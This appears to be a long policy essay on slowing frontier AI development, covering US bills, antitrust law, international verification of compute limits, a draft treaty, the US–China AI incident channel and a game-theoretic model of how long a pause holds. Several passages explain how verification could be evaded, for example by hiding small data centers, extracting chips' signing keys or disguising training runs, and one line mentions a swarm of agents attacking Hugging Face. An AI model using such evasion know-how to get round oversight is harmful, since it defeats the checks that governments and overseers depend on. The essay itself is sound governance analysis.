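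Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over 45 days. That would be a substantial penalty for the smallest company in the bill's top tier, which has revenue of $5 billion a year. A developer that thought it was weeks away from superintelligence might still consider the fine worth paying, but willful violations would also be crimes.

Anthropic's October draft would make a halt much slower. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the company and its users but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, it would not have to consider the harm of letting the model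 go ahead. Anthropic has some reason to fear arbitrary action by the executive branch, and Hashim says the government has targeted the company. But letting the court review an order after the halt, as in the FRONTIER Act, would protect a company without leaving a dangerous model running during the lawsuit.

Both bills are badly suited to pacing because they depend on an imminent risk from a particular model. A company could go through several rounds of self-improvement without any one model posing an imminent risk, and by the time one did, stopping might be much harder.

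### Why competition law gets in the way

Companies that can't wait for Congress could agree among themselves to slow down, but Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hard on rivals who agree to limit what they produce, and a promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to hold back better models closely resembles such an agreement. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers who sue can win three times their losses.

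Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The court rejected this argument and told the engineers to take it to Congress. A 1969 case is an even closer precedent for pacing AI because it concerned the speed of research. The Justice Department sued the big American car makers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled.

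A company can still slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining, and rivals can usually agree on technical safety standards. The danger starts when rivals agree on dates or compute limits, or tell one another their release plans.

Government permission could take several forms. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, and a company that follows one has a defense in court. FEMA used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. But Congress meant the act mainly to get things produced, so an agreement to produce better AI more slowly would probably face a challenge.

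Congress could also write a specific exemption, which the July summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention. But a binding rule would be a simpler solution. If the law requires every developer to wait 60 days, they don't need to agree to wait, and a company that would not have joined a voluntary deal has to wait too.

### Which proposals could limit the pace

Hashim and colleagues compare the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

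Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the administration does now. Both bills rely on independent organizations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to bounds on how fast its capabilities grow or on its research inputs. It could require a specified level of human oversight, which would let it ban full RSI. Bounds on inputs are probably more useful than bounds on capability growth, because measurements of capability growth are imprecise.

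Amodei's November package has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and pacing. The first three let people see what is happening, and only the last two would slow anything down. He also wants the law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. The position on state law is a marked change from October, when Anthropic's draft would have overridden the state laws on frontier AI.

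The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October it reported that some lawyers think a research exemption puts companies' internal testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission could keep a model from European customers while its developer kept using it in California to build the next one.

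| Proposal or law | Who checks | Could it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Only by blocking a particular dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes for releases, but less clearly for research inside companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, through bounds on capability growth or research inputs |
| Amodei's five principles | Embedded evaluators and auditors | Yes, through the wait and the capability thresholds |
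| White House accord | Outside evaluators | No, it promotes inspection |
| Institute for Progress | Depends on the measure | Yes, through incentives, but only after automated research crosses a risk threshold |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes for sales in Europe, but probably not for research elsewhere |

Pacing now appears in American legislation, but the strongest bill has one Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive.

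### Regulatory capture

David Sacks called the companies' request for rules a bid for regulatory capture, meaning they would shape the rules to suit themselves. The October draft gives his charge some support, because under it evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws would change and later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

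The thresholds in these bills make it less likely that big companies want rules only they can afford, which is the usual complaint. The July FRONTIER Act requires ongoing verification only from companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The risk that dangerous work at small companies will go unchecked seems more serious. Recursive Superintelligence, the startup that wants to automate AI research, had no product in May, so it would probably have escaped even the annual audit, which starts at $50 million in revenue. The regulator could raise these thresholds but apparently not lower them, although better algorithms will let smaller companies build dangerous models.

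Supporters of private verifiers think competition will keep them honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, expected that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Bullock is right about any market where companies choose their own verifiers. Licensing would help, and so would having the government assign verifiers, as Anthropic itself suggested in June.

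A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wants government to set the standards and wants audits to be mandatory and independent. In their September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), they also asked Congress to let states go further. That would give some protection against capture, since a company would have to win over several regulators instead of one. Londono (2026), however, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That may be true for child safety or content labels, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they can afford to comply with several sets of rules.

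### Weak state capacity

The other common objection is that the government couldn't do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an evaluation requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

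The number of people needed is small enough to make this plausible. Repeating at five companies the work METR did at Anthropic would take the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time people. Testing every model before internal use, or checking whether each job on a company's chips is really safety research, would take many more. The companies would also want to hire these people, at salaries the government can't match.

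An understaffed agency's effect on the pace of AI depends on whether models need its approval before they can go ahead. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, even harmless models would wait in a queue, and companies would press for quick approvals. Under a law that lets models go ahead unless the government objects, the same agency would miss problems, and development would continue at full speed.

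## How countries could check that a rival has slowed

An American regulator can demand a company's records and prosecute anyone who falsifies them, but it has no such power over a company in China, nor does the Chinese government over OpenAI. A deal between the two countries would need other ways for each to see what the other is doing, because otherwise neither could trust the other enough to slow down.

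### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could cover chips, training runs, research and deployed models, and each leaves different traces. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Training runs happen on those chips, so inspectors have to find the chips and then work out what they are computing. Research may leave only a few pages of text. A deployed model is a file that anyone holding it can copy, and the same model can answer customers' questions and help design its successor.

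Detecting a violation is much easier than proving compliance. Finding one secret data center is enough to show that a country is cheating. To prove that it is complying, a country has to account for all its chips and show that any unexplained chip time is too little to break the rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Suppose a country has a million H100 chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of their time. The other 1 percent equals 10,000 chips running nonstop, which could reach the limit in about 28 hours. If the limit were 300 times as high, they would need almost a year. So the lower the limit, the less unexplained chip time inspectors can tolerate.

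In practice, countries would settle for a good chance of catching a cheat in time. If three independent checks each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, together they would have a 66 percent chance. But a project that needed only three months would have about a 23 percent chance of being caught. The checks also wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that hides a data center well may defeat several of them at once.

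### Finding and counting the chips

The simplest check is for each country to declare its AI chips and let foreign inspectors count them. Cameras can then show whether anyone removes them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 cameras and maintains over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Counting declared chips would not reveal any that a country kept off its declaration.

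New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data center. This would miss chips sold before tracking began, and also China's growing domestic production unless inspectors could enter Chinese factories too.

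Satellites and power records can reveal large undeclared sites. According to Scher and colleagues, data centers with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000. It is unclear whether agencies could find a site with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 150 megawatts, but 1,000 draw only about 1.5, no more than many ordinary factories. A site with 1,000 H100s could still complete a banned training run in 12 days.

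Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer while the chip was somewhere else.

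### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit how they are used. The operator logs every job, and a verifier reruns a random sample to check that the results match. If 1 percent of the logged work were fake, rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake. But the reruns would need a data center that both countries trust not to leak the code, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

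Limiting the connections between chips requires less trust. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates to its numbers, while chips serving customers mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore group the chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and only a slow one to the outside. The sets could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join one large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

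Slow connections between sets of chips would not enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's, because a single set of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations by itself in about three months. They also would not stop a model from doing AI research, because the output is text or code, which a slow connection can carry.

Power use alone doesn't reliably show what chips are doing, because a government could disguise training as something else. A secure processor attached to each chip could give better evidence by comparing the chip's memory with the job its operator declared. The processor would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected that it would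 take another two to five years to develop devices that could withstand tampering by a government.

Deployed models are even harder to check, because inspectors have to know about every copy. The most promising approach is to secure the model so well that it can't leave a data center, then watch that data center closely. Developers might also train models to refuse to help break an international agreement, but this would only work if they had already solved a good part of alignment.

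### The hardest case: research

Better algorithms let developers train the same model with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100 chips would need two years for the larger run and about a week for the smaller one. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, that hundredfold reduction would take about two years. Some gains also come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

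A limit on chips alone therefore gets weaker every year, and inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. To check research, they have to monitor people. They could interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in companies that used to do AI research, and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

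That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. AI agents do much of the work at the leading labs, so a few loyal researchers with many agents might do what used to take a whole department, and fewer people would know about it. Whistleblowers are also likely to be rarer in an authoritarian country, so Washington would know less about Chinese labs than Beijing would know about American ones.

Research does leave some traces. The draft treaty would let developers use only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Research also takes chips, both for AI agents and for experiments. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant claimed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, a secret research group without many chips would make slow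 progress.

| Check | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspectors' counts | Ready, given access | Undeclared chips |
| Tracking from the factory | Feasible soon, given access to factories | Chips already sold, smuggled chips and unmonitored factories |
| Satellites and power records | Ready for large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Training within one group, and models doing research |
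| Rerunning logged jobs | Needs a data center both sides trust | Chips outside the log |
| Devices on chips | Probably two to five years | Chips without the device, and successful tampering |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready | Small loyal teams, especially with many AI agents |

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty combines nearly all of these checks. It aims to prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and either could veto its decisions. The main limits are:

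| What it limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training | Above 10^22 operations | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Chips in one place or network | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

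These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about three times the training compute allowed for a new model. But sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 that year, so hardly any hobbyists would own enough to need monitoring.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. It would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing, after the developer had disclosed all its code and data. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

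The 16-chip threshold is low enough that a single unmonitored group of chips would need two years to complete a banned run, but 100 such groups, linked in secret, could do it in a week. The treaty therefore counts chips that work together as one group, wherever they are, and restricts research on training across scattered chips. It also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or AI chips more efficient. People could still use existing models and develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

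Scher and colleagues list the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also admit that the treaty depends on advanced AI still needing many chips, and that the political will for it didn't exist.

The treaty's biggest weakness now is its age. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to do much toward building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require more invasive checks. AI agents now do so much research that an updated treaty would need those checks, which are among the least developed verification methods.

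### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. AI then improves more slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035. Development pauses from that point until 2040. Researchers have to publish their ideas, and each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's compute.

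| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Delay it to 2040 so that alignment research can get ahead |
| More capable general AI | Not allowed | Allowed up to the level of top experts, then paused |
| Compute | Tracked, with possible limits on production | Keeps growing and drives most progress |
| Algorithmic research | Narrowly defined kinds banned or controlled | Public, but deliberately slowed |
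| Response to cheating | Diplomacy and sanctions first, then disruption | Destruction of the cheat's compute |

Plan A restricts the AI industry less than a ban would, but it gives inspectors more work. A ban makes any large training run a violation, while Plan A can allow them, so inspectors have to judge how capable the resulting models are and check that the model they test is the one the developer uses. The amount of compute also keeps growing, so the same 1 percent of unexplained chip time allows a bigger secret run each year.

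The requirement to publish is the most disputed part. One critic feared that somebody would publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, which would make monitoring data centers pointless. The critic wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to keep Chinese officials constantly present in American labs, and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then have the algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

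Keeping AI research secret makes it harder for outsiders to build superintelligence, but sharing it builds more trust between two rivals, because each has less reason to worry about what the other has discovered. A government could still read everyone else's research and hide its own.

One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A does slow algorithmic progress significantly, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The author was open to stricter limits if there were the political will and a way to reduce the harm. Plan A also describes a more drastic "Plan S", and concedes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

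Someone who worked on the scenario for months prefers to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithmic research continue, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors could enforce this more easily than limits on research, because chip factories are easier to watch than researchers. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed would fall almost 250-fold in five years, so the plan works only if scarce compute greatly slows the research.

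Plan A's 2029 deal could easily come too late, because superintelligence could well arrive before 2028 by the group's own November forecasts.

### What carries over from arms control

In June, when Anthropic asked for the option to slow down, it pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The main one is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

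The treaty is an encouraging precedent because the two sides deeply distrusted each other and still allowed inspections for 13 years. Each country could station inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray them, without entering the factory. The x-rays mattered because the Soviet factory also made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one. Inspectors at data centers would similarly have to tell permitted work from banned work without seeing everything.

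Declarations, cameras, inspections at the gate and the rule against interfering with the other side's satellites would all carry over to AI. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

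An AI slowdown would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one proved a violation. Chips are legal and useful, and nobody can tell from outside what they are computing. Missiles also need flight tests, which other countries can observe, while a training run can take place entirely indoors. And AI improves so quickly that hardware allowed under an agreement could be enough to train a banned system a few years later, a problem the INF Treaty did not face.

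A small violation could also matter much more than it did in nuclear arms control. A few hidden missiles would not have made much difference to countries that kept thousands of nuclear weapons, but if one secret project builds superintelligence, it may be too late for other countries to respond.

Detecting a violation of the INF Treaty didn't settle the matter. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two countries were still arguing when the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI project could finish before a dispute that long was resolved. Countries would therefore have to agree in advance what evidence justifies a response, or what happens when one of them refuses an inspection.

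### Secrets and concentrated power

Foreign inspectors could learn secrets that help their own country's companies or armed forces. Checks such as timing a chip's replies or limiting its connections reveal the fewest secrets, but they also give the weakest evidence about what the chip is doing. Inspectors would get much better evidence by reviewing code and rerunning jobs, though they would also see far more secrets.

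The draft treaty tries to limit this by having staff log all access to data and by forbidding inspectors to take any of it away. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, could rely more on automated checks and allow foreign inspectors less physical access. Armed forces probably wouldn't agree otherwise, but the reduced access also makes those sites the obvious place to cheat.

Inspectors can still remember what they read. A stolen algorithm would be less useful while large training runs were banned, but it would give a head start to a country that later broke the agreement. For now, inspections might add less to this risk than expected, because the leading companies' algorithms are already easy to steal, as Christiano warned. If the companies improve their security, inspectors will become a more important source of leaks.

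The objection about power is more serious. The treaty would gather nearly all AI chips into places that two governments can monitor, and it allows for devices that could switch the chips off remotely. Governments would also track researchers. Countries outside the treaty couldn't legally buy AI chips from its members.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. This argument is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see the treaty as creating dangerous powers now to prevent a distant danger. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. These would help but would be hard to enforce against the two governments that run the system.

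### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to something far more modest. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, leaving chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Apart from using "AI" instead of Trump's "SI", China's statement nearly matches the American one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

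*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese computers, a quick warning over it might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But each country would be reporting on itself, so the channel can't show whether either has slowed down.

Much about the channel is still undecided, or at least unpublished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could make relations more stable.

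The United States and China held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump also rejected "globalist regulation", a position that would be hard to reconcile with allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

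## How long a pause between rivals could last

Even a pause that both sides could verify would get harder to keep over time. Companies keep building data centers during a halt, so a country that cheats in the third year has far more chips than one that cheats in the first, and the other side has less time to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause and then watch each other for a breakout, a secret resumption of development. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months.

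### A leader and a follower

The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses top human experts in every field. Capability, F, is 0 at the start of this period and 1 at the end. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and going from 0.5 to 1 takes only about three of those months.

Compute, C, doubles every six months. If a fixed share of it goes to research, capability grows at a rate proportional to

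φ(F) × √C

Here φ(F) is how productive research is with an AI of capability F. It rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, which is how the model includes self-improvement. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, and compute quadruples every year, so potential research speed doubles every year if capability stays the same.

The follower starts six months behind. Its capability, F_B, grows at the rate

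own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction δ, about 10.6 percent, of the remaining gap. At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Gan takes the figures of six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates for China. The 81 percent is the value that makes the model fit both figures, and nobody has measured it.

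During a mutual pause, the gap between the leader and the follower stays the same, while the follower's potential research speed keeps doubling every year. A follower that broke out on the first day would catch up in 12 months. If it broke out after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. The leader has to discover the breakout and restart within that time.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

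Gan gives both countries the same payoffs. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and a country that keeps pausing while its rival advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race.

Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of doing so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country they catch ends up in a race, so breaking out is worth

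3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This must be at most 2.5, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032.

Both countries also have to accept the monitoring. It lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and the pause is otherwise worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

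| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

"Deterrence" here is a weak standard, because the monitoring in the first row would make cheating unprofitable while catching only 32 percent of breakouts in time. That won't reassure anyone who thinks one successful breakout could end the world. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time.

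### What moves the date

How long the pause lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the pause holds until month 31.8. After that, so little remains of the planned 36 months that a cheat couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, the pause can't begin. A slow response also shortens the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the pause holds until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

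The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the payoffs raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries will then give up more to keep it, and it holds until month 25.5.

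Similar rivals have a harder time keeping a pause. On its first day, a follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up. At the standard monitoring cost, the pause could never begin. At half that cost it could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the rivals are also equal in capability, the one that breaks out of the pause takes the lead at once, so how long the pause lasts depends on how large a lead has to be to matter. If the lead has to equal 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause holds until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the pause never begins.

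In this model, Washington's lead over China gives it time to respond. That is awkward for negotiators because China would want to close the gap, and Peter Salib thinks China will never accept permanent second place.

### Slowing down while the rival races

Gan also simulates a leader that slows down alone. In the simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A monthly risk ceiling in the leading country raises it to 97 percent, and a rule that only older models may do AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules lower the danger from the leader's own AI when the calculation leaves out the follower. But they slow the leader mostly in the late stages, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up and the world then has two very dangerous projects at the same time.

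Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. If 5 percent of compute goes to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent.

These results assume that the first country to reach the top level ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its project. If both projects run to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent under either a race or the risk ceiling, 97 percent under the older-model rule and 86 percent under the compute shares. The risk ceiling and the older-model rule are then no worse than racing, though nothing the leader does alone helps much. The results are a good reason to test domestic rules against a racing rival, but they give little reason to reject these two.

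### How far to trust the dates

The date of month 18.9 is much less certain than it looks. Gan calls the payoffs illustrative, and no evidence supports the particular values. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in a race instead of 50 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the date would fall to month 10.8.

The payoffs also assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered the follower breaking out would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the leader's threat to join it believable, but the pause would then hold only until month 10.4. If full-speed development had a 25 percent chance of catastrophe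 instead of 75, the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would last about three days.

The date is also too early because the model assumes that a follower wins by passing the leader's frozen capability. In the simulation, even a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower advanced would reach the top level first, in month 39.6. So a breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

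Some assumptions hardly affect the date. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the date would move only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The basic mechanism is also sound, because a country with more chips can catch up faster. But I wouldn't plan a treaty around any date from this example.

### Capping chips, and a five-year pause

The model uses a fixed rate of compute growth, but governments can change that rate. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date would come sooner, at month 10.9. If factories only replaced worn-out chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, and Gan's equations would put it at about 15 months on every date.

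A milder cap would keep chip production at its level when the pause began. Over five years, compute would grow about eightfold instead of a thousandfold. At the end of the pause, the follower would still need about eight months to catch up. That is more than the critical 6.89 months, so a five-year pause would hold if the other inputs stayed the same.

A chip cap doesn't stop research on algorithms, though, and better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability nearly as fast as compute grows in the model. So the cap would slow AI progress only a little unless the agreement or the shortage of chips also limited research. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and chip factories, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They chose a milder treaty so that people could keep using today's AI.

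By the end of the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the follower could catch up in about a month at Gan's rate of compute growth, and monitoring would have to cost a sixth of what the example assumes.

But the model assumes a country can run its whole research program in secret, which is hard to do when inspectors are counting chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If half of a country's compute normally goes to research, a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would have 3 percent of the usual research compute and run at about 17 percent of the usual speed. Making up for that would take about 30 months of compute growth, which moves the date from month 18.9 to about month 49. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden supply wouldn't grow. By the plan's calculations, such a project would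 need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Politics may end the pause sooner. *Introducing Plan A* names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the people who wrote the plan see a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance is about 28 percent over five years and about even over the 11 years from the deal in 2029 to 2040.

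### What starts a pause and what ends it

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but left all three open.

A date is the easiest trigger for a pause to agree on, but it may have little to do with the danger. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely but is harder to measure. METR's analyses of the speedup at Anthropic gave widely different figures, and a government that didn't want to pause could pick the lowest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests thresholds such as an AI that can replicate itself without help, but admits that nobody has defined capability levels in a way developers couldn't game.

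Scher and colleagues would start a pause early, before anyone has trained a dangerous model. The drawback is that the time available to respond starts running out as soon as the pause begins, unless chip production slows too.

Ending a pause is harder still. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none that defines when its goal has been met and the whole treaty can lapse. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement:

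| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

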